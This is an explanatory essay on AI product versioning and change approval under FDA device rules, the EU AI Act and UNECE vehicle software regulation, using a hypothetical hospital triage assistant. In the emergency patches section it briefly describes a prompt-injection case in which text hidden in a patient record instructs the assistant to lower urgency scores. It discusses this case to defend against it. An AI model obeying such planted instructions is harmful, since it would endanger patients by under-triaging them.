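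Scoring rules can matter even more than the questions. Anthropic reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% under strict scoring. A firm that switched from the strict rule to the lenient one could report a large improvement without changing its product. If an AI model grades the answers, the record also has to identify that model, because Garcia and colleagues warn that AI graders can favour answers produced by the same model that is grading. Human graders also disagree, so the triage record states how many doctors judged each case.

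The test result also depends on who uses the system. Ong and colleagues point out that small differences in how users phrase a request can significantly affect how reliable the answer is, and that regulators have no good way to track unapproved uses. The triage firm tested its assistant on notes written by trained nurses. If the hospital put the assistant on its website, patients would describe their symptoms in their own words and without vital signs. The 94% result would no longer apply, even though every technical field in the record would be unchanged.

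Results by subgroup can reveal a decline that a reviewer would miss from the overall figure alone. The triage assistant escalated 85% of urgent cases in which the patient needed an interpreter and 94.8% of the others. Suppose a later version escalates 56 of the 80 interpreter cases and 884 of the other 920. The total is again 940 of 1,000, but the rate for patients who need an interpreter has fallen from 85% to 70%. Eighty cases give a fairly rough estimate, so the record should always show the counts beside the percentages.

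### A version number that works for vehicles

Vehicle regulators have already put a version identifier into law. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs software updates to vehicles and came into force in January 2021. It works alongside type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before manufacturers sell it. The regulation introduced the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), which UNECE defines as an identifier the manufacturer sets to represent information about the software relevant to a particular approval.

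The X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so a steering identifier begins with "RX79", and the rest identifies a version of the steering software, as UL Solutions' *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains. For each identifier, the manufacturer must keep a register of the software covered before and after every update, with data for checking that the files are intact. Under the 2021 text, the manufacturer must change the identifier when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. The identifier can stay the same after minor fixes, but the register still lists them.

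This arrangement would suit AI products. A hospital could read a short number on the triage assistant's screen, and an investigator could use it to find the full record. Separate numbers for separate approvals would also help, because a change in how long the firm stored patient notes would change its data protection number but not its clinical number. The vehicle rules also connect the identifier to the evidence. Template wording reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, requires manufacturers to identify all hardware and software that influence performance, and testers to append this information to the test report.

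Regulators are still deciding how far to extend the system. A proposal of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add software identification provisions to 13 vehicle regulations and let manufacturers seek approvals that distinguish new vehicles from those already on the road. AI firms face the same problem when one hospital keeps an old version and another receives the new one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that the international carmakers' association doubts that repeating the provisions in each regulation adds much, and that it warned in February 2026 of circular references.

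The bigger difficulty with a hosted model is limited access. A carmaker can list and check the files installed in its vehicles. The triage firm can do this for its prompt, guidelines, tools and threshold, but it cannot inspect the supplier's weights, router or filter. For those parts it can record only the model ID, the platform, the dates and the supplier's written promises. If the supplier changed its filter, the assistant's version number would stay the same until somebody noticed. A contract could require the supplier to issue an identifier for the whole service, including safeguards and routing, which the firm could then record.

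## Deciding which changes reopen an approval

With a version record, a firm can state exactly what it has changed since the test. Someone then has to decide whether the product must go back to the regulator because of the change. The US rules for medical devices and the EU AI Act each contain a criterion for deciding this.

### The FDA's default test

Many medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before a major change to the intended use, or before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)). The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

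Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), manufacturers of devices that need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. This rule omits the word "significantly", so it covers more changes. Under either rule, a manufacturer can avoid a separate filing for changes that the FDA has authorised in a predetermined change control plan (see FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024).

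FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) divides the 510(k) rule into questions, which the manufacturer answers in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the manufacturer records its reasoning and normally need not file.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, a record is again normally enough.
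3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? Or does it involve a new or altered safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? In either case, the manufacturer probably has to file.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, the manufacturer probably has to file.

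A manufacturer that finds no reason to file still has to consider some special cases, such as a complete rewrite of a core algorithm. The FDA guidance is not binding and predates today's language models, but the agency still listed it as final in June 2026.

Whether a change only restores a device to its specification depends heavily on what the specification says. The FDA gives two examples in which a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In one, the programmers had wrongly coded a correct requirement, so the manufacturer only has to document the repair. In the other, the requirement was badly worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite it and add a database, and must therefore go on to the questions about risk.

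This question is harder for a trained model. Suppose the hospital triage assistant's rate of escalating urgent cases falls from 94% to 88% as the patient population changes, and retraining brings it back to 94%. The retrained model may miss different patients than the original did, so the firm can't show that it has only restored the old device. It could make that claim more easily if it had reversed a faulty update by reinstalling the tested version.

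The FDA illustrates the question about safeguards with a surgical robot that stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer lets the instrument move further before stopping, it needs a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer's own analysis showed the extra movement was safe. If it improves the calculation to avoid false stops but keeps the old limit on movement, this question does not trigger a new 510(k).

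A change that improves a device can also require a filing, because a significant effect may be positive or negative. If the risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must file even if all its own tests succeed. When a manufacturer has decided not to file, good test results can confirm that decision, but it should reconsider if the results are unexpected.

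Two parts of this advice suit conventional software better than AI. The FDA notes that changes to modular code are less likely to have unintended effects elsewhere. Neural networks provide much less of that protection, as the experiment with insecure code showed. The FDA also advises manufacturers to judge software risks by severity alone if they cannot estimate the probability of harm. The triage firm can estimate how often its model misses common kinds of urgent case, but very rare failures may not appear in its sample.

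### Small changes add up

For every change, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the most recently cleared version. This prevents small losses from adding up without review.

Suppose four updates to the triage assistant each cause it to miss eight more of the 1,000 urgent test cases. Each update lowers the share of cases escalated by only 0.8 percentage points from the previous version, but together they reduce the number escalated from 940 in the tested version to 908, a loss of 3.2 points. A firm that compared each update only with the previous version might never find a change large enough to report.

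The EU AI Act has no equally explicit rule on cumulative change. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. The think tank CERRE published his paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to. He argues for leaving routine updates outside the regime, which would suit such companies, but the periodic checks would add to their work.

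### The EU AI Act's test

Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider (the company responsible for the system under the Act) did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. Second, the change either modifies the intended purpose that the provider had assessed or affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

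Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The provider doesn't necessarily have to repeat every part of the assessment. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product law, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. These changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, which doesn't obviously include an engineer retraining a model every quarter. Such retraining may still not count as a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) excludes any change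 that the provider foresaw or planned. A firm should describe the data, limits and tests for the retraining, since a plan merely to "improve the model" is too vague to assess.

The law is also unclear about how certain a change's effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128 covers those that "may affect" it. Under the article's wording, a firm could retrain its model, find that it still met every requirement and conclude that the change was not substantial. The recital supports a stricter reading, closer to the FDA's "could", but recitals only guide interpretation and do not impose duties themselves.

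If a hospital makes a substantial modification to the triage assistant it bought, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original firm must then give the hospital sufficient technical documentation, information about known failures and targeted access for testing. The firm doesn't have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the original firm about the modification, so a contract should require this.

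The EU has not yet issued official guidance on the test. Article 96 of its AI Act requires the Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's plans. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines the Commission issued in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. At national level, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a section on the subject in its *Conformity assessment guideline*.

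### Older systems

Under Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, a system that was on the market before the high-risk rules took effect comes under them only after "significant changes" in its design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

Suppose two firms sell similar tools for screening job applications. One starts selling the day before the rules start to apply to recruitment on 2 December 2027, and the other starts the day after. The later firm needs a conformity assessment before it can sell. The earlier firm could continue for years without one, but its first significant change would make the whole high-risk regime apply to it, so it has a strong reason to postpone improvements or call them minor. It also has no earlier assessment under the Act in which it could have foreseen the change.

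In a recital, European Union legislators equate a significant change with a substantial modification. The recital refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only design. If the first firm offered its tool, unchanged, for deciding promotions, the article's wording alone might leave the tool outside the Act, while the recital suggests the Act would cover it.

### EU medical devices

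AI medical devices also come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation under Annex IX of that regulation, the manufacturer needs the body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

Devices still on sale under certificates from the older directives lose their transitional treatment if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG 2020-3, provides a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes. Schnurr recommends it as a model for the AI Act guidelines. Its method would transfer well, but its classifications of changes might not, because they determine whether a device can keep relying on an old certificate.

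The AI Act makes its own requirements part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer follows a single procedure. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that this also applies to devices under Annex III, which lists emergency triage. But the AI Act and the medical device rules still have separate tests for a change. For example, if the triage firm stopped logging some of the assistant's decisions, it could breach the AI Act's record-keeping requirement without affecting clinical performance.

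This overlap may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection.

### Six changes to one product

The table applies both tests to the triage assistant. It assumes that the firm has a 510(k) clearance with no authorised change plan, and that the firm foresaw none of these changes in its first EU assessment.

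| Change | FDA test | EU AI Act test | What is unclear, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on last year's cases | Probably file: detection of urgent cases could change significantly | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example on accuracy | EU answer unclear: no threshold says how much an error rate must move |
| Prompt edit to shorten explanations | Record only, if urgency scores cannot change significantly | Not substantial, if compliance is unaffected | Both unclear: a change of wording may also alter scores |
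| New tool that orders blood tests | Probably file: a wrong or missing order is a new cause of harm | Probably substantial: the assistant gains a new function and more autonomy | Fairly clear; a tool that only displays information would be harder to classify |
| New editions of 9 of the 212 guidelines | File if the new advice could significantly alter clinical performance | Substantial if the new advice affects compliance | Both unclear: the answer depends on the content of the guidelines and the wording of the specification |
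| Alert threshold raised from 60 to 70, so fewer patients reach a doctor | Probably file: the firm has weakened a safeguard against serious harm | Probably substantial if more urgent cases go without an alert | EU answer unclear if the first assessment covered a range of thresholds |
| Urgent security patch | Record only, if it has no other effect | Normally maintenance, if compliance is unaffected | Both unclear if the patch changes what the model reads or may answer |

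Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a filing even if the performance claims stay the same, because the rewrite can affect performance indirectly. The guidance doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a rewrite when it replaces every weight but leaves the surrounding code untouched.

A prompt fits the FDA's definition of software, which includes electronic instructions that control a device's output, so the firm can't treat prompt 13 as mere text. It could run the old and new prompts on the same cases before deciding whether to file. But if its risk assessment had already found that the edit could have a significant effect, the firm would still have to file, even if the test results were good.

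The firm can prevent some disputes about the guideline library by writing a better specification. Replacing nine texts changes the product if the specification lists 212 particular texts, but a new edition arguably stays within a specification that describes the product as giving advice from current national guidelines. Even this broader wording would not cover every case, since a new guideline could change which patients count as urgent.

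Both tests can miss problems that arise between products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an agreed plan, which makes the model more accurate. But the alarms get worse, because the second system now receives scores on a different scale from the one it was validated on. This can happen without a substantial modification to either product. Hospitals should therefore tell vendors which other systems use their products' outputs, and vendors should announce when the meaning of a score changes.

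A gradual release can also make it unclear when a change took place. Firms often give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. According to Schnurr, this might count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a firm should establish which it is before the first real user receives the update.

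### Emergency patches

The FDA's flowchart has no exception for urgent changes. A manufacturer can normally release a narrow security patch immediately because it has little effect on the device. A fix for dangerous clinical behaviour is more likely to need clearance, because the FDA expects a filing when a manufacturer intends a change to significantly affect safety, for example after adverse events.

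For an AI product, the two kinds of repair can overlap. Suppose an attacker can hide text in a patient's record instructing the triage assistant to lower the urgency score. The firm adds a filter that deletes suspicious sentences before they reach the model. The filter improves security, but it might also delete a genuine note about chest pain. The firm therefore has to consider clinical risk and performance as well as cybersecurity.

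While it waits for clearance, the firm might reinstall the last cleared version, if that version does not have the same weakness. It could also switch the assistant off and let nurses decide without it. If the firm has bundled several changes together, it can immediately release those that need no filing, as long as they work without the rest. This is a good reason to keep security patches separate from new features.

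The EU definition has no exception for urgency either. Under the Blue Guide, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, uses a similar definition of substantial modification. Schnurr reports that, under the draft guidance on the Act, firms should consider whether an update creates new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since issued guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

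If a high-risk AI system comes under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act, the law treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A patch that preserves this status must still leave accuracy and human oversight intact.

Exit terms can require the firm to report an emergency patch within a day and repeat its clinical tests soon afterwards, but they cannot waive a filing that the law requires.

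### Who decides what is significant

In both systems, the firm normally makes the first decision about its own change, and it saves time and money if it decides that the change is minor. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "significant" differently. Firms have a lot at stake in how the agency defines the term. Its 2011 draft revision of the guidance caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review.

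One reply is that the firm has to document its decision. Device manufacturers must record their changes, including those that need no new 510(k), and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. When they next file, they should also describe earlier changes that would have appeared in the original submission, so FDA may learn of an old decision then. The legal basis for these records has changed since 2017, and in a notice on its companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), FDA tells manufacturers to check the current quality management rules.

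Documentation makes it easier to find a weak argument that a change is minor, but the firm still writes that argument. If the firm never files again, it may never have to explain its minor changes to a reviewer. The records are more useful if the regulator has already set the baseline and the test cases, because the firm then can't choose a comparison that suits it.

Inspection lets someone outside the firm disagree with it. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse an inspection it has ordered. However, these powers cover only some systems, chiefly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities remain responsible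 for most others, including AI medical devices. Any inspection will probably take place after the update has reached users.

Liability can make a lenient decision expensive. Under the AI Act, a provider that skips a required conformity assessment risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and can hold a manufacturer liable for defects that its updates introduce. But a patient whom the triage assistant wrongly ranked as non-urgent may not know that the hospital used AI, let alone that the firm had changed the threshold the week before. Liability is an even weaker deterrent when harms are small and spread over many people, such as slightly worse rankings for one group of job applicants.

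These replies reduce the firm's freedom, but they mostly take effect after release and rely on the firm's own records, so the objection is strongest for changes that could cause serious harm before anyone inspects them. For those changes, a regulator can replace the general word "significant" with a list. Schnurr proposes lists of changes that do and do not qualify, supported by performance thresholds where feasible. EU banking rules already use numerical tests for some model changes, and US radio rules sort changes into classes. For the triage assistant, the list could require prior approval for adding any tool that can act on a patient's care and for any threshold change that sends fewer patients to a doctor. The firm would still judge ordinary prompt edits itself but would have to submit its reasons and test results each quarter, and the regulator could rerun a sample of the tests.

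## Approving changes in advance for medical devices

A regulator can avoid many disputes over whether a change is significant by reviewing the change in advance. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application for the device. The plan lists future changes and the tests each one must pass to go ahead without a new application.

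### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed these plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on software that uses machine learning. Manufacturers retrain such software often, and under the ordinary rules they could need a new filing each time. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the agency explicit authority to accept the plans, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*.

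Under section 515C, a manufacturer does not have to file for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must keep its intended use, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that it must also remain safe and effective. The FDA can attach terms to the plan, such as performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended after a change.

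The section applies to all devices, with or without AI. In August 2024, the FDA published draft guidance on plans for devices in general, and finishing it appears to be one of the agency's priorities for 2026, according to HLC's *AI as health care*. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

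The reissue seems to have changed the policy references without changing the procedure. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order. The FDA's page for the August version describes the same three-part plan, and Brown and Szewczyk list the same application routes, flowchart and example scenarios. One of the old references, in a footnote, directed manufacturers to the Blueprint's list of characteristics to consider when they collect data, including disability and national origin. A firm that relied on that footnote should check the August text.

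### What a plan contains

The first part is the description of modifications, where the manufacturer lists what it intends to change. The second is the modification protocol, where it explains how it will develop, test and release each change. The third is the impact assessment, where it weighs the benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers seek advance approval for a small number of specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients who were underrepresented in the original data. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or staff will install the updates, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

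A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA generally expects the indications for use (the patients and conditions named on the label) to stay the same too, because it finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for new patients or conditions. It accepts proposals for devices that retrain and update themselves, but suggests firm limits on how much an automatic update can change.

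The table shows what a plan might contain if the hospital triage assistant were a US device and the firm wanted to retrain it every year. The middle column follows the FDA's guidance, and the entries in the right column are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer has to settle | Possible entry for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change, and what the new version must achieve | Retrain yearly on new adult emergency cases, to reduce false alerts; keep the inputs, tools, threshold and users |
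| Protocol: data | Where new cases come from, who decides the right answers, how test cases stay hidden from developers | Test cases from hospitals that supplied no training data; three doctors judge urgency |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the system change, and what starts the process | Model weights only; start each January, or earlier if a set fall in performance occurs |
| Protocol: evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Compare with the tested version and the version in use; separate limit for patients who need an interpreter |
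| Protocol: update procedures | Installation, notice to users, monitoring, return to an earlier version | Notify hospitals, show the version number on screen, keep the old version ready to restore |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Retraining may help with common complaints and harm detection of rare ones; include rare cases in the test |

The FDA wants the manufacturer to assess changes together because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. Suppose the triage firm also planned to add new editions of its guidelines. Retraining and the new guidelines might each raise urgency scores slightly. Each change could pass its own test, but together they might send doctors more alerts than they can answer.

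The protocol must also specify what happens when a new version fails a test. If the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave out the change. The manufacturer can test again only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to repeat a test until the version passes.

A short table in the plan should match each change to its methods. In the FDA's sample, three changes share one update procedure, but each has its own evaluation method. The agency also recommends that the device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of an update, without revealing trade secrets.

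### Using a plan, and departing from it

When a manufacturer with an authorised plan wants to change its device, it works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the description of modifications includes the change. If not, the default test for device changes applies.
2. If the change is included, the manufacturer develops and tests it exactly as the protocol requires.
3. If it followed the protocol and the new version passed, it releases the change, updates the labelling and keeps a record. It does not file.
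4. If it could not follow the protocol, it probably has to file before release, since a plan contains only changes that would normally need a filing anyway.

If a manufacturer changes a device in breach of its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and federal law prohibits selling such devices across state lines. The FDA can seek to seize the devices or obtain an injunction. A manufacturer can safely skip a planned change, or file an ordinary application instead.

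The plan applies only to the device version the FDA authorised it with, according to the FDA's webinar slides of January 2025. A manufacturer that makes a major change outside the plan must therefore submit a plan again with the changed device. It generally must also file to change the plan itself. The FDA quotes each plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter, so an inspector can tell which promises were in force.

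In its next filing, the manufacturer should summarise the changes it has made under the plan. The FDA will use the summary to understand the current device, but it does not intend to review again whether the changes were adequate. For many updates, the only outside review therefore takes place before the update exists. An inspector may later find a breach in the manufacturer's records, but a poorly designed test that the FDA accepted at the start could stay in use for years.

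Congress limited the effect of these plans on other products. A company that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan must use the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a rival could base its application on an update that the FDA had not reviewed.

### The patient monitor

In one of the hypothetical cases in the FDA's guidance, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has a plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To pass, an updated version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, can fall below the original device's by no more than an amount fixed in advance, called the non-inferiority margin.

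The manufacturer follows the protocol, false alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within the margin. It can release the new version without filing.

The FDA gives no figures for the case, but suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. Leaving aside sampling error, any update that detects less than 87% would fail, even if it performs almost as well as the previous version. Small losses therefore cannot add up as they did over the triage assistant's four updates.

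Comparing updates only with the original version can miss a drop from one update to the next. If one update raised detection to 95%, the next could fall to 88% and still be within three points of the original, but patients would be worse off than before the update. The FDA therefore generally advises comparing a new version with both the last version and the original. A plan should set a limit for each comparison.

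In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer discovers that it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but must file first, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. Such a test would have to settle how many hours ahead a prediction counts as correct and what doctors should do with a patient who still looks well.

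The false alarm rate did not fall in this scenario, so the retrained model also seems to have missed the plan's target. Even without the new claim, the manufacturer would have had no clear basis for releasing the model under the plan.

### The ventilator software

Another FDA example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The original data included too few patients with a particular condition. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model for those patients and adapt it to individual hospitals, provided the recommendations vary less and meet set criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events. If the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release the new version at those hospitals.

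In the scenario that fails, the manufacturer plans the same change but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer in each test case) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even though the FDA had agreed to the change itself.

This is strict, but a new reference standard can change a score even when the product stays the same. In the triage test, three doctors judged which cases were urgent. If the firm later counted only admitted patients as urgent, it would drop some difficult cases from the count, such as a patient with chest pain whom doctors treated and sent home. The assistant might then seem to miss fewer urgent cases. A firm that uses an AI model to grade answers faces the same problem when it replaces that model.

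Protocols should therefore cover foreseeable problems with the reference standard. The triage firm could name a substitute for a doctor who leaves, or require the new panel to judge some of the old cases so that a reviewer can see whether it is more lenient than the old one.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, software from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2, which IMVARIA developed under the plan, with the authorised version 1. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

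Version 2 was a substantial change. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it combines the two networks' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and version 2 identified 37 (44.6%). Version 2 also gave three fewer false positives among the other 217 patients. These gains were not statistically significant, but the plan required only that version 2 meet the original performance targets and be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues estimated that the true change in sensitivity was between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

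A ten-point margin is wide for this product, since a loss of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 found. The company based the margin on the statistical uncertainty in version 1's results. That uncertainty is larger when the original test is smaller, so a regulator that accepts this method may allow the widest margins for products with the least evidence.

Reusing patients is also a limitation, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. None of the patients had been in the training data, and developers had no access to their outcomes in the original study. But if a company tests version after version on the same 300 people, it gradually learns which design choices suit them. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this and how they will keep data representative of current patients. Registries and trials collected these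 cases between 2005 and 2018. A new trial for every update would be slow and expensive. A cheaper remedy is to keep the old cases for comparison and add a batch of recent ones each time.

### Why few devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the 43 had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The share with all four was also 72%. These figures cover only public information, and items missing from it may be in the confidential application.

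*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), a preprint, reports similar results for radiology, the specialty with the most AI devices. It covers FDA records up to April 2026, which list 870 different radiology AI devices. Only 34 of them, about 4%, had a plan. The public documents for those 34 averaged 5 on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, with scores ranging from 0 to 8. For nine of the 34, the researchers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's database and its summary of the device.

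None of the radiology summaries described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital could learn from such a summary that the manufacturer may retrain the product, but not how much its performance would have to decline first.

The low totals partly reflect timing. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 plans in the third quarter of 2023, and its guidance was only a draft until December 2024. In radiology, 22 of the 34 devices with plans received clearance in 2025. But at least 255 radiology AI devices received clearance that year, so plans remained rare after the guidance was final.

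Dabek and colleagues concluded that manufacturers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, and that the barriers to wider use remain unidentified. Some possible barriers follow from the rules. A manufacturer has to design tests for versions it has not built, perhaps before it knows what customers will want. The public summary may show competitors what it intends to do. If the FDA finds faults in the plan that the two sides cannot resolve, it may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, which gives a company eager to start selling a strong reason to withdraw it.

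Some manufacturers may also have little use for a plan. Minor changes need no filing even without one, and the changes with the greatest commercial value, such as detecting another disease, are usually outside the intended use. Dabek and colleagues call low use a possible "missed opportunity", which is true when a manufacturer postpones useful retraining to avoid a filing. Not having a plan does not harm patients if the product rarely changes. The published counts do not show how many manufacturers are in each situation.

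### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, sought a more radical change. It petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement if the manufacturer met certain conditions. The types included software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, estimates how likely an area is to be cancer, or moves urgent scans up the queue. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and chosen a proportionate plan for supervising the product after sale.

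The case for the petition relied on two safeguards. A manufacturer that already held a clearance had shown the FDA that it could develop and test such software, so a full review of its next product would be less useful. The users are also licensed radiologists, who see the scan as well as the software's output and would notice if the software got worse. This argument has some merit, because supervision after sale can reveal failures that a test on old cases would miss, and hundreds of repeated reviews take time that the agency could spend on riskier products.

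The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, replying that a clearance is evidence about one device and that a company skilled at one task may not know how to gather suitable data or establish the right answers for another. It cited its own records for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis product. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

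This evidence weakens the case for the first safeguard, because it shows that experienced companies still submitted inadequate tests. It is less informative about harm, because a hold means that reviewers wanted more or better evidence, and some of the products may have been safe from the start.

The FDA also rejected the argument about radiologists. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell whether the software has correctly flagged a cancer until after a biopsy. A radiologist may notice a nonsensical result, but a rise in missed cancers from five to seven per thousand scans would be very hard to detect from one reading room. The petition also gave the agency no way to evaluate the individual supervision plans. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it.

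The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change plans to achieve some of the petition's aims. A plan would help a company that wanted to retrain a cleared product, but not one that wanted to sell software for a new disease, since the changes have to stay within the product's intended use. The FDA also examines the tests in a change plan before the manufacturer runs them, whereas under the petition the manufacturer could have chosen its own tests and sold the product without showing them to anyone.

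### Other countries

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published joint principles for change plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent. The principles are not binding and each regulator makes its own decision, but a manufacturer can use them to prepare one set of tests for all three countries.

Japan's scheme differs more in substance. Since 2020, a manufacturer has been able to ask the authorities to confirm a plan for future changes to any kind of medical device. It then notifies the health ministry before making each planned change. An American manufacturer can release a planned change without notifying the FDA, unless its authorisation requires notice. The Japanese notice is a small burden, and it gives the regulator an up-to-date record of which version is on sale.

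The EU AI Act's exemption for changes that a provider planned in its first assessment serves a similar purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of those changes must be, and calls the American plan the most developed model available. A provider that wrote its description in the FDA's three parts would give a notified body something definite to assess, though the body could still ask for more.

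### What a sandbox can borrow

A sandbox is a good place to write a change plan, because the firm, the regulator and the test data are already together. The regulator could ask the firm which updates it expects to make in the next year, and use the sandbox test to set the pass marks for them. It could also hold back some of the cases collected during the test, so that later versions can be tested on cases the developers have never seen.

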